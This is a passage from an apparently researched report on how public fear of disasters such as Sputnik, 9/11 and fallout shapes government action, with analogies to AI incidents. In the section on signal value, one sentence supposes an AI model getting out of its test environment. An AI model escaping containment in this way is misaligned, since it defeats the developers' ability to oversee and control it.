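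Paul Slovic uses the term "psychic numbing" for the same tendency in responses to mass death. In a simple model, concern grows as *N*ᵇ, where *N* is the number of deaths and *b* is less than 1. If *b* were one half, 10,000 deaths would cause only 100 times as much concern as one death, and the last of those deaths would add about 1/200 as much as the first. In a 1997 study by David Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues, people said how many lives a medical research institute would have to save each year to deserve a $10 million grant. The median answer was 9,000 if the disease killed 15,000 people a year and 100,000 if it killed 290,000, so each life saved counted for much less when the death toll was higher.

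This appears to contradict the finding that people especially dread events that kill many at once, and the proposal that an accident's harm to society grows faster than its death toll. These ideas are compatible if the possibility of mass death puts a danger in a more frightening category, within which further deaths add little fear. An AI disaster that could kill a million people might then frighten the public about as much as one that could kill a hundred million.

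Charities try to overcome numbing by showing donors one person. In a 2007 experiment, Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Slovic gave people $5 and invited them to donate some of it to Save the Children. Those who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave $2.38 on average, while those who read statistics about millions of hungry Africans gave $1.14. Adding the statistics to Rokia's story reduced donations to $1.43. Psychologists call this tendency to be more generous towards a specific person the identifiable victim effect.

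The evidence for this effect is much weaker than its fame suggests. In 2016, Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley combined the available studies and found an average correlation of only 0.05 between identifying a victim and people's willingness to help. Maximilian Maier and colleagues repeated the 2007 research with about 1,000 people online and reported no effect in 2023. The effect may depend on the story, the cause or the year, but it does not appear reliably.

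Even a reliable effect on donations would be weak evidence about fear, because a reader can pity Rokia without expecting to go hungry. Hearing about a victim of an AI incident probably frightens people only if they also think the same thing could happen to them or to someone they love.

### Does vividness persuade?

In 1982 Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed the experiments in *Stalking the Elusive "Vividness" Effect* and found little evidence that a vivid message persuades better than a dull one, although journalists, campaigners and many psychologists have taken this for granted. Adding pictures, using colourful language or showing a message on video usually did not change people's judgements. The main exception was that one person's story often influenced people more than statistics did, but this might be because people find statistics hard to use.

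Taylor and Thompson suspected that laboratory experiments hid an effect of vividness, because participants read even dull messages when an experimenter tells them to. At home they might skip the dull message and read about a plane crash instead. Vividness could therefore mainly affect what people notice, and do little to convince them once they are paying attention. If so, a dramatic AI incident would draw attention to AI more reliably than it would change people's views of how dangerous AI is.

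People may keep believing in the power of vivid messages because they think such messages sway others. In a 1988 study by Rebecca Collins, Taylor and colleagues, colourful messages did not change participants' own attitudes, but participants expected them to persuade other people.

Later research found an effect under narrower conditions. A 2016 meta-analysis by Jérôme Blondé and Fabien Girandola found that vivid messages were, on average, modestly more persuasive. The effect depends largely on which part of a message is vivid. Kurt Frey and Alice Eagly showed in 1993 that colourful details can make a message less persuasive, probably by distracting people from its argument. Experiments published by Rosanna Guadagno and colleagues in 2011 suggest that vividness helps when it illustrates the central point and the argument for that point is strong.

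Whether stories or statistics persuade people better also depends on the subject. In a 2020 review of 61 studies, Traci Freling and colleagues found that statistics were generally more persuasive than anecdotes. Anecdotes were more persuasive when the topic was a severe threat, health or something that affected the reader personally. These are the topics most likely to cause fear, so the older intuition that stories persuade better may be right for the cases this report covers. But the studies mostly measured the effect of a single message soon after people read it, while a national news story reaches people repeatedly, alongside other people's attempts to explain it away.

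### Dangers that nobody has experienced

When a threat has no past cases, there are no memories or victims to make it vivid. This was the central point of Elke Weber's 2006 article on why global warming "does not scare us (yet)". She argued that worry comes mainly from the fast, emotional side of the mind, which learns from experience and association. Most people in rich countries knew about climate change only from scientists' descriptions of gradual changes and distant probabilities, which they could understand and believe without feeling alarmed.

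Weber drew on experiments that compare described risks with experienced ones. In a 2004 study by Ralph Hertwig, Weber and colleagues, people chose between losing 3 points for certain and taking a 10% chance of losing 32. Of those who read the odds, 64% chose the certain loss. Others had to learn the odds by pressing buttons and watching the outcomes, and only 28% of them chose the certain loss. Many pressed so few times that they rarely or never saw the large loss, so the gamble looked safe.

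The same arithmetic applies outside the laboratory. If a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, a person has about a 74% chance (0.99³⁰) of living through 30 years without one, and so without any experience that would make them fear it. People who have just lived through the disaster might fear it too much, because recent events weigh heavily when people learn from experience. Weber's account therefore predicts that people will worry too little about a rare danger for long periods and then too much after it happens.

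Past experience can also limit what people prepare for. Tversky and Kahneman quote a 1962 study by the geographer Robert Kates, who found that people living on flood plains were "very much prisoners of their experience". They seemed to think they didn't need to worry about losses larger than those from the worst flood they remembered. Similarly, a small AI incident would give people an example of AI going wrong, but it might also lead them to expect future incidents to be about as bad.

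Another explanation for weak fear of unfamiliar dangers is psychological distance, the sense that something is far from oneself. According to Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman, an event can seem distant because it is far away in time or space, happens to other kinds of people, or may never happen. The more distant it seems, the more abstractly people think about it. Human extinction caused by AI seems distant in time and far from certain, although by definition it would include the person thinking about it.

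Distance cannot be the whole reason for a weak response to climate change, because most people already see it as happening now and near them, as Anne van Valkengoed and colleagues found in a 2023 review. In a 2012 paper on a British survey, Alexa Spence and colleagues found that people who saw climate change as closer were more concerned about it, but concern might make a danger feel close instead of the other way round. Experiments that present climate change as a local or immediate threat have had mixed results, and some have made it feel closer without making people more willing to act.

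### Can a film take the place of experience?

Tversky and Kahneman thought that fiction could make a danger seem more likely. They remarked that many readers must have thought accidental nuclear war more likely after seeing a film that portrayed one vividly. They had no data for this, but ten years later American television provided an unusually large test.

On 20 November 1983 about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, an ABC film that showed a nuclear attack on Kansas City and the slow deaths of survivors in nearby Lawrence. Supporters of a nuclear freeze, a halt to building new weapons, hoped the film would turn the public against President Reagan's arms policy, and conservatives feared it would. Researchers had prepared surveys to compare opinions before and after the broadcast.

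The film had very little political effect. William Adams and colleagues surveyed Americans by telephone just before and just after it aired and found almost no change in views on defence policy or the likelihood of nuclear war. Stanley Feldman and Lee Sigelman interviewed the same people before and after the broadcast and found limited effects, some of which seemed to come from the news coverage around the film. Janet Schofield and Mark Pavelchak found larger changes among students on the subject the film depicted. Viewers became more pessimistic about surviving a nuclear war and more inclined to act to prevent one.

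The effect may have been small partly because most Americans already believed that a nuclear war would be horrific. The film gave them images of such a war, but no evidence about which policy would prevent it. Supporters of the freeze could take the film as an argument for fewer weapons. Secretary of State George Shultz, interviewed on ABC straight afterwards, presented it as a reason to continue the government's policy of deterrence and arms reduction.

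A film might affect people's judgement of a danger more when the danger is less familiar. Anthony Leiserowitz found that Americans who had seen *The Day After Tomorrow*, a 2004 film about sudden climate change, were more worried about global warming than those who had not. But people who were already worried may have been more likely to see it, and too few Americans saw the film for it to shift national opinion.

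*The Day After* may have had its most important effect on Reagan, who saw it in advance at Camp David and wrote in his diary that it "left me greatly depressed". He later pursued deep cuts in nuclear weapons, and some historians give the film part of the credit. But he had disliked nuclear weapons for years, and within weeks of seeing the film he also received a sobering Pentagon briefing on the plans for nuclear war.

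## How does fear of one event become government action, and how long does it last?

Reagan watched *The Day After* in private and had the power to act on how it made him feel. Most people lack that power and usually learn about a danger from somebody else. Reporters, officials, campaigners and legislators all play a part in turning an event into a new law, and any of them can make the event seem bigger or smaller than it was.

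### How a small event becomes a large one

*The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) tries to explain why accidents that experts consider minor sometimes cause enormous public concern. It compares society to a stereo receiver. Scientists, government agencies, journalists, campaign groups and friends act as "amplification stations", which pick out parts of a message, add their own interpretation and pass on the result. People then respond by avoiding a product, protesting or demanding new rules, and other people react to the effects of those responses.

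The effects can spread well beyond whoever caused the problem. When Switzerland destroyed 200 tons of contaminated Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese in the 1980s, rival French producers were pleased at first. But worldwide consumption of the cheese then fell by more than 25%, regardless of who made it.

Kasperson and colleagues thought that news would alarm people more if there was a lot of it, if experts disagreed about the facts, if the story was dramatic, or if its language called up frightening associations. But distortion can begin before journalists are involved. In 1984 the US Environmental Protection Agency assessed the pesticide ethylene dibromide when the public was very anxious about contaminated food and water. The agency concentrated on those two sources, although it knew that people also breathed in a significant amount from leaded petrol. The public therefore heard about the danger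 in food and water but not in the air.

The same process can make a danger seem smaller than it is. The public took little interest in indoor radon or driving without a seat belt, even though the evidence of harm was strong.

An event's signal value is what it suggests about the chance of further and worse events, apart from the harm it did. A train crash can kill many people without causing much concern beyond their families, because people are familiar with trains and think they understand why trains crash. A small accident at a nuclear reactor or a genetic engineering laboratory can alarm a whole country if people conclude that the operators don't understand the technology or can't control it.

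An event can have high signal value without an accident. If officials resign on grounds of conscience, people may suspect that managers are hiding something. A regulator who assures people that a pollutant is less dangerous than other everyday risks can seem not to care who gets hurt. People who hear that an AI model got out of its test environment may decide that its developers can't contain it. A stolen database is likely to have less signal value because it resembles many earlier thefts.

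Ortwin Renn and colleagues tested parts of this framework in 1992 using 128 hazardous events. The number of people exposed to a danger influenced public concern more than the number killed or injured. The framework still describes reactions afterwards better than it predicts them. Almost any outcome fits it, because a strong reaction counts as amplification and a weak one as attenuation.

### Worry that feeds on itself

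*Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) explains how concern can keep growing without new evidence. In an availability cascade, people express a worry, which makes it easier to call to mind and therefore more plausible, so more people express it. Some join in because they know little about the subject and reasonably treat other people's worry as evidence. Others have doubts but keep quiet or pretend to agree because they don't want to seem callous. Activists whom Kuran and Sunstein call "availability entrepreneurs" try to start cascades that help their cause.

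One of their examples is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, next to a site where a company had buried chemical waste. In 1978 residents led by Lois Gibbs began a campaign that attracted reporters from across the country. The government eventually moved hundreds of families, and in 1980 Congress created the Superfund programme to clean up toxic sites. Kuran and Sunstein argued that the evidence of harm to health was weak, and that sceptical officials found it very hard to say so. A defender of the residents could reply that people living next to a chemical dump were right not to wait for proof.

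Experiments suggest that messages about dreaded risks become more alarming as people pass them on. Jagiello and Hills (2018) gave people balanced information about a topic and asked them to describe it to the next person in a chain. The messages became more negative at each step, especially on topics that people dread. Showing people the original information again did not correct the bias.

Kuran and Sunstein accepted that such campaigns sometimes benefit society, but they wanted to protect civil servants from sudden public demands and give everyone easy access to a scientific database of risks. A database would help with a chemical whose effects scientists have measured, but it would do less to settle an argument about AI escaping human control, because experts disagree about how likely that is and have no past cases to count.

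### Which disasters change policy?

Even a very worried public rarely has a specific law in mind. The political scientist John Kingdon argued in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) that government acts when people recognise a problem, a workable proposal exists, and politicians are willing to adopt it, all at the same time. Specialists often work on proposals for years before others take an interest. An accident or an election may then open a "policy window", a short period in which they can attach their proposal to a problem that politicians want to solve. If no proposal is ready, the window closes without government action.

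The Exxon Valdez oil spill of March 1989 opened such a window. Congress had argued about oil spill liability for well over a decade without passing a comprehensive law. After the tanker spilled about 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska, Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act within 17 months, using many ideas from the earlier bills.

A focusing event is a sudden, harmful event that brings a problem to the attention of the public and policymakers at the same time. In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland compared how earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents affected the agenda in Washington. Their effect depended on damage and deaths, but also on news coverage, the number of people affected, and whether organised groups used the disaster to argue for policy change.

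The clearest contrast was between earthquakes and hurricanes, which can be equally destructive. Witnesses who spoke to Congress about hurricanes mostly discussed disaster relief, whether or not they were talking about a particular storm. Witnesses on earthquakes also focused on relief when they discussed a particular earthquake, but otherwise they mainly discussed the National Earthquake Hazards Reduction Program, which supports research and safer building. Seismologists and engineers had formed a community that wanted to prevent damage and knew how to do it. No such group existed for hurricanes, so one storm after another led mainly to money for rebuilding.

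Nuclear accidents had a different problem. The industry and its opponents were both well organised, but they disagreed about whether an accident such as Three Mile Island had done any harm, let alone what should follow from it. AI may be more like nuclear power than earthquakes in this respect. Many groups have proposals, but some want to slow AI development and others think slowing down is the danger. But Birkland's comparison covers only four types of disaster in one country, so it is more useful for identifying what can go wrong than for estimating how often it does.

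### Frightened people and angry people

Whether an event frightens or angers people affects what they ask government to do. Frightened people usually feel uncertain and unable to control what happens next, while angry people are fairly sure who is responsible and feel able to do something about it. Psychologists therefore expected frightened people to see more danger than angry people after the same event.

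Jennifer Lerner and colleagues tested this about two months after the attacks of 11 September 2001, in *Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism* (2003). Their nationally representative sample contained 973 Americans aged 13 to 88. They randomly assigned some to news material chosen to frighten them, such as a report on bioterrorism, and others to material chosen to anger them, such as a report of people celebrating the attacks.

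In one experiment, fear raised people's estimates of the risk of terrorism and the number of precautions they planned, while anger lowered both. People who were already fearful or angry before the experiment showed the same pattern. Women saw more risk than men, and differences in emotion explained 60 to 80% of that gap. Even angry people weren't realistic about the danger. On average, participants thought they had about a one in five chance of being hurt in a terrorist attack within a year.

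Fear and anger also led to different policy preferences. Frightened people were more likely to favour conciliation, such as better relations with Muslim countries, while angry people were more likely to favour deporting foreigners without valid visas. ScienceNOW's *Emotions Sway View of Terrorism Risk* (2003) described the angry group as preferring tougher policies. Baruch Fischhoff, who led a follow-up study a year later, warned in Medical News Today (2005) that angry people may also overestimate how well anti-terrorism programmes will work.

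Using surveys from the same period, Huddy, Feldman and colleagues (*Threat Anxiety and Support of Anti Terrorism Policies*, 2005) distinguished how threatened Americans thought the country was from how anxious they felt. People who perceived a serious threat were more likely to support military action, while anxious people were less likely to.

More recent evidence supports the importance of anger but weakens the contrast with fear. Wayne (2023), in *Terrified or Enraged?*, gave 5,499 American adults a news story to read. Most read an invented report of a terrorist attack that had killed at least two people. Of those readers, 62% felt more anger than fear and 18% felt more fear than anger. Wayne then asked some groups to write about what made them angry or afraid. Both emotions increased support for retaliation, and the effect of fear was more certain.

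Anger significantly increased people's wish to punish the attackers because they deserved it, while fear increased their wish to stop the attackers from striking again. This contrast is tentative, because the effects of anger and fear on the wish to punish did not differ significantly. Wayne also analysed 922,217 Twitter posts from the weeks after 16 real attacks. The language was more angry than anxious after nine attacks, and more anxious than angry after four. WashU's *Research shows anger, not fear, shifts political beliefs* (2025) describes work by other psychologists that similarly attributes the move towards conservative and militaristic views after such attacks more to anger than to fear.

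These findings matter for AI because many AI incidents, unlike earthquakes, have a company to blame. People can be angry with a firm that released a dangerous model, especially if it ignored warnings, and may then want fines, compensation and the dismissal of executives. Those measures could make the company more careful, but they wouldn't set rules for the whole industry. If anger has the same effect as in Lerner's experiment, anger at one reckless company could even make people think another incident is less likely.

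Blame can also increase concern. Kasperson and colleagues thought that the wider effects of an accident often depend less on the injuries than on whether people can blame someone and whether they think the responsible institutions did their job. If the public decides that no AI company can control its models, anger at one company could become distrust of them all. Researchers haven't tested which reaction is more likely. The experiments on anger concerned terrorists, who intend to kill, and people may judge a negligent company differently.

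Anger may also divide people along party lines. In Wayne's experiment, Democrats reacted more strongly to an attack by white nationalists and Republicans to one by jihadists, so the average effect of reading about an attack was small. Making all participants angry cut the partisan gap in support for retaliation by about half. Americans might similarly disagree about an AI incident if they associate the company involved with one party.

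Politicians may act to avoid blame even when the public isn't demanding anything. McGraw, Todorov and Kunreuther (2011) found that people blamed officials for a terrorist attack according to how severe and upsetting it was, and largely ignored how unlikely it had been. An official who reasonably spends little on preventing a very unlikely attack can therefore expect no credit for good judgement if it happens.

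### How long does concern last?

In 1972 the American economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle" with five stages. At first, experts worry about a problem that the public ignores. Then an alarming event makes the public notice it, and people are confident that it can be solved. They gradually realise how much a solution would require, including from themselves, and their interest fades. Finally, the issue gets little attention for a long time, though it occasionally returns to the news.

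Downs thought the cycle was most likely when a problem hurts a minority, most people benefit from its cause, and the subject stops being exciting. Many harms from AI could fit this description. If a chatbot harms a small number of users while millions find it helpful, the majority may lose interest once they learn a remedy would make the product slower, more expensive or more restricted.

Demand for flood insurance shows a similar rise and fall. In a 2014 study, the economist Justin Gallagher found that the number of policies in American communities rose by about 9% in the year after a flood, then slowly returned to its previous level. The number also rose, by about a third as much, in communities that had not flooded but shared a television market with one that had. News coverage therefore led people to buy insurance after floods they had only watched.

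Fear of terrorism has been more persistent. John Mueller and Mark Stewart examined American polls in a 2018 analysis for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Just after the attacks of 2001, 58% of people were very or somewhat worried that they or a relative would become a victim of terrorism. The figure fell to around 40% by the end of the year and stayed there for about 15 years, even though very few Americans died in terrorist attacks during that time.

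The share of Americans who named terrorism as the country's most important problem fell much further than worry about it. That share has not exceeded 20% since 2002, because wars and the economy took terrorism's place. Concern briefly rose again after the London bombings of 2005 and the rise of the Islamic State in 2014.

Government can also keep working on a problem after the public has lost interest. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) counted 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 when the US government created, replaced or abolished an agency or part of one. Almost every policy area had a clear peak, usually while public concern was highest or just afterwards. Defence, for example, had 13 changes in the 1930s and 250 in the 1940s. The number then fell, but no later decade had fewer than 29.

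In the five policy areas where Peters and Hogwood compared the periods before and after the peak, activity was on average 66% higher afterwards. Once an agency exists, it has a budget, and its staff and the people who depend on its services have reasons to defend it. A brief period of fear can therefore have lasting effects if government creates an institution before the fear fades. The figures may exaggerate this, because the federal government was growing throughout the period and an agency can change its name or structure without changing what it does.

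### Do repeated incidents build concern or dull it?

Habituation is the weakening of a response to a repeated event. It is the main reason to doubt that a series of small AI incidents, such as those OpenAI disclosed in 2026, will gradually persuade the public that AI is dangerous. But evidence from other hazards is mixed on whether people get used to repeated warnings.

Tornadoes provide some of the best evidence that false alarms are harmful. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter studied American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of past warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in that share raised expected deaths by 12 to 29%. The likely reason is that people had stopped taking shelter. However, Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter found in 1998 that earlier false alarms had little effect on whether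 residents of the Carolinas evacuated before a hurricane. Residents may forgive a forecaster when they can see that the storm was real but changed course.

The effect of a near miss depends on how people interpret it. In experiments published in 2012, Catherine Tinsley, Robin Dillon and Matthew Cronin asked people to imagine facing a hurricane after earlier storms had spared their home. People who saw the earlier storms as disasters that did not happen became less willing to protect themselves, while those given details, such as damage close to home, that made them see a disaster that almost happened were more willing.

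Concern can fade even when people first recognise how close an attack came to succeeding. *Evolving Risk Perceptions About Near-Miss Terrorist Events* reports a field study and two laboratory experiments on failed attacks. People's sense of danger was high at first but declined with time, as it does after a successful attack, partly because they came to think the failed attack had been less close to succeeding. Campaigners who want to use a near miss therefore have little time, since the public may later remember it as less serious than it seemed.

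Kingdon noticed that one event rarely puts a subject on the political agenda unless it confirms an existing worry or similar events follow. A series of incidents is more likely to build concern if each seems worse than the last or reveals the same unsolved problem. If incidents keep ending harmlessly, though, they may become as familiar as train crashes and lose some of their signal value. People might then stop being alarmed by a type of failure that is still dangerous.

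### Do leaders respond to fear or make use of it?

Political leaders may want a policy long before the event that seems to cause it. On this view, fear makes action politically possible but doesn't determine what the action is, and may not be the reason for it. This is consistent with Kingdon's account, in which the proposals that pass through a policy window usually existed before it opened.

American drug regulation is a good example. Senator Estes Kefauver began investigating the pharmaceutical industry in 1959, mainly because of its high prices. By 1962, his bill to regulate the industry was in serious trouble. That summer, Americans learned that thalidomide, a sedative, had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe. Frances Kelsey, an official at the Food and Drug Administration, had kept the drug off the American market. Within months, Congress passed a law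 whose best-known provision required companies to prove that new drugs work. But thalidomide was an effective sedative that wasn't safe, and the existing law had already allowed Kelsey to block it.

Public alarm mattered in this case, because the bill might have failed without it. But someone studying public fear in 1962 would not have predicted the new requirement, because it came from what reformers already wanted. An AI disaster could similarly help pass laws on children's use of chatbots, competition with China or some other existing cause, whether or not those laws would prevent another disaster.

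Leaders can also influence the fear itself. In the 1992 book *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion*, the political scientist John Zaller argued that people learn what to think about distant issues largely from politicians and commentators they already trust. Wayne concluded that an angry public constrains leaders, but that leaders have considerable power to direct its anger towards policies they prefer. A poll taken after a president calls an event a national emergency therefore measures the president's influence as well as the public's reaction to the event.

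Mueller and Stewart take the opposite view of counterterrorism, arguing that politicians and the media mostly responded to the public's fear rather than creating it. They point out that Americans remained worried about terrorism whatever the government said or spent. This is good evidence that leaders cannot easily calm a frightened public, but weaker evidence that the public chose the policies, because people who are afraid of another attack may accept almost any measure that is supposed to prevent one.

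The order of events can help separate these explanations. If public fear drives policy, concern should rise before leaders commit themselves, and leaders should do things they previously opposed or ignored. If leaders are using the event, their plans should predate it, and they may begin to act before polls show what the public wants.

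## Did public fear drive past mobilizations?

Polls support the idea that public fear drives mobilization much more strongly for the attacks of 11 September 2001 than for Sputnik. For nuclear fallout, two reactor accidents and Covid-19, the size of the response often had little to do with how frightened people were.

### Sputnik and the alarm in Washington

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, a metal sphere 22 inches across that carried little more than a radio transmitter, on 4 October 1957. Two months later, only about 4% of Americans had seen Sputnik or its successor in the sky. Many more had heard a recording of Sputnik's beep, or read that a rocket able to launch a satellite could also carry a nuclear warhead to an American city.

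The usual account of Sputnik is that Americans panicked. In *Sputnik and the Origins of the Space Age*, Launius called "hysteria" the only word for the mood the day after the launch and compared the effect on public opinion to that of Pearl Harbor. Some officials thought so at the time. Less than two weeks after the launch, the United States Information Agency informally studied public opinion, and NASA's summary of its report mentions "near-hysteria" in the United States.

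Donald Michael, a social psychologist, compared this story with the surveys and found little support for it. He published his review of the polls in 1960, but he had already presented many of the figures at a briefing recorded in *American Reactions to Crisis* (International Affairs Seminars of Washington, 1958). Six months before the launch, half of Americans had never heard of an Earth satellite. After it, the Opinion Research Corporation found that 13% thought the United States had fallen dangerously behind, 36% thought it was behind but would catch up, and 46% thought it was at least level with the Soviet Union. In Minnesota, 65% believed the United States could launch its own satellite within 30 days, though it took almost four months.

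Other polls suggested that people were interested but not overwhelmed. Buono's *The Province of All Mankind* (2025) reports that 59% of people interviewed in Baltimore named the satellite as the most important event of the previous week. Others named the World Series, their own affairs or the crisis in Little Rock, Arkansas, where the governor was resisting school desegregation. Opinion was divided when Gallup asked people in Washington and Chicago whether Sputnik was a serious blow to American prestige. Michael's briefing reports that 50% said yes, while Buono reports that 43% said yes and 46% said no. Michael concluded that any trauma Sputnik had caused was in Washington and not among the general public.

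But most of these questions were about knowledge, surprise and prestige. A person could expect American engineers to catch up and still fear a missile attack in the meantime. Questions about missiles and war got more worrying answers. American Heritage (1997) reports that Gallup soon found half of Americans thought the Soviets were ahead in missiles. By early 1958, more than a third thought Soviet missiles could destroy most American cities within hours, and one in three expected a third world war by the early 1960s. These figures don't show how much of the fear was due to Sputnik, since there are no answers to the same questions from before the launch, and Americans already knew that the Soviet Union had hydrogen bombs.

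The dates may explain part of the disagreement. In Wall's *Sputnik Moments*, Launius, a former chief historian of NASA, said that the first satellite caused excitement but no panic, and that the mood changed after two later events. On 3 November the Soviets launched a much heavier satellite with a dog on board, and on 6 December the Vanguard rocket exploded on live television while trying to launch the first American satellite. This account contradicts Launius's earlier description of the morning after Sputnik, but it agrees better with the polls.

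Politicians and journalists had raised the alarm well before then. After the launch, Senator Stuart Symington called for an investigation and said the country's future might be at stake. Lyndon Johnson, then the Senate majority leader, opened hearings on 25 November. Both men were leading candidates for the Democratic presidential nomination in 1960. *Eisenhower for Our Time* describes the historian Yanek Mieczkowski's argument that "elite voices" created the crisis. Some of them sincerely thought the country was in danger, and others saw that President Eisenhower was vulnerable. Defence companies and scientists also stood to gain from higher spending.

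Newspapers covered the threat heavily. Wilkinson found in *The Soviet Sputniks and American Fears about the Militarization of Outer Space* that within 48 hours of Sputnik's launch, the American media were treating it as proof that the Soviets were ahead in missiles. Wilkinson thinks the media largely created the crisis, but also that some prominent people were truly afraid. When Eisenhower's budget director predicted that everyone would forget Sputnik within six months, the former diplomat Perle Mesta replied that in six months "we may all be dead".

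Eisenhower had good reason to be calm, because secret photographs from U-2 spy planes showed that the Soviets had made no preparations to deploy long-range missiles. He could not reveal this without exposing the flights. But he believed the public was frightened, and on 7 November he told the National Security Council he had learned that "fear had pervaded the population of the United States".

Michael thought leaders had misjudged the public because they relied on the amount of news coverage and what commentators said. The White House also received hundreds of letters, many asking for more defence spending or even higher taxes, but letters can be just as misleading. At the same seminar as Michael, the social psychologist Raymond Bauer described an earlier tariff debate in which 90% of the mail to Congress favoured protecting American industry, although polls showed that a majority supported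 the trade law the letter-writers opposed. A politician today could make the same mistake about an AI incident by treating headlines and messages from campaigners as a measure of how the public feels.

The government's response was large and fast:

- In November 1957 Eisenhower appointed a White House science adviser and created the post of guided missile director at the Defense Department.
- In February 1958 the department set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency, now known as DARPA, to develop new military technology.
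- In July Eisenhower signed the law that created NASA, the civilian space agency, which opened on 1 October.
- In September Congress passed the National Defense Education Act, which paid for more teaching of science, mathematics and foreign languages.

The defence budget also rose by about $2 billion, partly because of the Gaither Report, a leaked study by a panel that Eisenhower had appointed six months before Sputnik. The report warned that American bombers would soon be vulnerable to a surprise attack and recommended spending another $3 billion to $5 billion a year. The education plan also had earlier origins. Marion Folsom, the secretary responsible for education, recalled that he and Eisenhower had decided before the launch to emphasise science and mathematics, because a bill to build classrooms was unlikely to pass while Congress was arguing about desegregation.

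Belief in a public panic probably did more to produce the response to Sputnik than panic itself. The public did put some pressure on President Eisenhower. Gallup found that his approval fell from 79% in January 1957 to 57% in November, although Little Rock and a weak economy also hurt him. But he conceded less than his critics wanted, and many of them had made their demands before any poll showed widespread fear.

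### After 11 September 2001

Millions watched the World Trade Center collapse on live television, and the attacks killed almost 3,000 people. The public was clearly alarmed before the government acted. Since the 1990s, Gallup had been asking Americans how worried they were that they or a family member would become a victim of terrorism. The table lists results from *Terrorism*, a collection of Gallup's polls, beside the government's main measures.

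| Date of poll | Very or somewhat worried | Government action at about that time |
|---|---|---|
| 7–9 April 2000 | 24% | None comparable |
| 11 September 2001 | 58% | Grounding of all civilian flights |
| 14–15 September 2001 | 51% | Congress approves $40 billion and the use of military force (14 September) |
| 5–6 October 2001 | 59% | War in Afghanistan begins (7 October) |
| 19–21 October 2001 | 43% | The Patriot Act expands surveillance powers (26 October) |
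| 26–27 November 2001 | 35% | A new law creates the Transportation Security Administration (19 November) |
| 2–4 September 2002 | 38% | A new law creates the Department of Homeland Security (25 November) |

Worry had been falling, but it rose again in early October. Gallup dates this second increase to just after the first anthrax case was reported on 4 October. Somebody was posting anthrax spores to journalists and politicians, so the danger no longer seemed limited to skyscrapers and aeroplanes.

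Even in September, though, most people were not terrified. *Even After Attacks, Majority of Americans Not Living in Fear of Terrorism* (Saad and Carroll, 2001) compared polls from the first week and found that between 12% and 31% of respondents expressed a high level of fear, depending on the question. In a Newsweek poll, 12% said they felt "a lot less safe" where they lived and worked. In an ABC News/Washington Post poll, 59% were worried about flying because of terrorism, but only 9% had cancelled a planned flight.

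People were more pessimistic about the country than about themselves. On 7 October, 83% told Gallup that further terrorism in the United States was likely within weeks. Gallup's *Americans' Worry About Terrorism Nears 5-Year Low* reports that 46% named terrorism as the nation's most important problem that month. Someone in Nebraska could reasonably expect another attack on New York and want the government to prevent it, yet feel safe at home. Personal worry may therefore understate how much the public wanted action.

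John Mueller and Mark Stewart's argument that the public drove counterterrorism policy is strongest for the first months after the September 11 attacks. Congress passed major laws within weeks, and the Senate approved the Patriot Act by 98 votes to 1. President Bush and House Republicans resisted making airport screeners federal employees, but gave way in November. The spending continued long after that. In a Cato Institute analysis, Mueller and Stewart put the increase in domestic security spending since 2001 at well over $1 trillion, although an American's chance of dying in a terrorist attack at home was about one in 50 million a year.

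Fear explains less about what the laws contained. The Justice Department had asked for some of the Patriot Act's surveillance powers years before the attacks. In early 2001, a commission led by the former senators Gary Hart and Warren Rudman had proposed a homeland security agency, but the proposal got little attention. Bush initially opposed creating a new department. He changed his mind in June 2002, when personal worry had fallen to about 40% and Congress was investigating why the government had missed warnings of the attacks. He may have been responding to embarrassment and pressure from Congress as much as to public fear.

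It is also hard to say what would have happened if the public had stayed calm. Almost any government would retaliate against a group that had killed thousands of its citizens, and officials had their own reasons to expect a second attack. The order of events would look the same whether public fear caused the mobilization or the attacks alarmed the public and the government separately. Public fear probably made the response faster, larger and harder to oppose.

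### Fallout in milk and teeth

Public fear of radioactive fallout from nuclear tests grew much more slowly. On 1 March 1954, Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific, was far more powerful than its designers had expected. Its fallout covered a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, and one of the crew died that September. Scientists soon realised that smaller amounts of fallout were falling all over the world.

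One of the main worries was strontium-90, a radioactive substance that the body treats like calcium. Rain carried it onto pastures, cows ate the grass and children drank the milk. The strontium then collected in their growing bones and teeth, where it could increase the risk of cancer. People could not see or taste it, and families could not easily avoid it without giving up milk. On the psychometric scales, it would score high for both dread and unknown risk.

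The public took some time to notice fallout. In a broadcast kept by the Boston station WGBH, the science journalist Earl Ubell cited two surveys from the 1950s in which at least a third of Americans had never heard of it. But in 1957, about half of the people Gallup asked thought fallout was a real danger. Support for a ban on testing rose from about 20% in 1954 to 63% in 1957, although the answers depended on whether the question said the Soviet Union would stop testing too.

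From December 1958, a group of scientists and other residents in St Louis made the danger visible by asking parents for their children's baby teeth and measuring the strontium-90 inside. The average child born in the city in 1963 had 50 times as much as one born in 1950, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Incisors in the heartland*. The figure was alarming partly because the starting level was close to zero. In late 1961, after the Soviet Union had resumed testing, Time's *The Atom* reported that most American children carried about ten units of strontium-90, while scientists considered a sustained level of 50 units hazardous.

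Experts disagreed about what such numbers meant. The chemist Linus Pauling estimated that the fallout from a single 50-megaton bomb would cause 40,000 babies to be born with physical defects over the next few generations. The physicist Edward Teller, who had helped develop the hydrogen bomb, thought people grossly exaggerated the danger. Time also quoted the US Public Health Service, which said the fallout did not justify "undue public concern".

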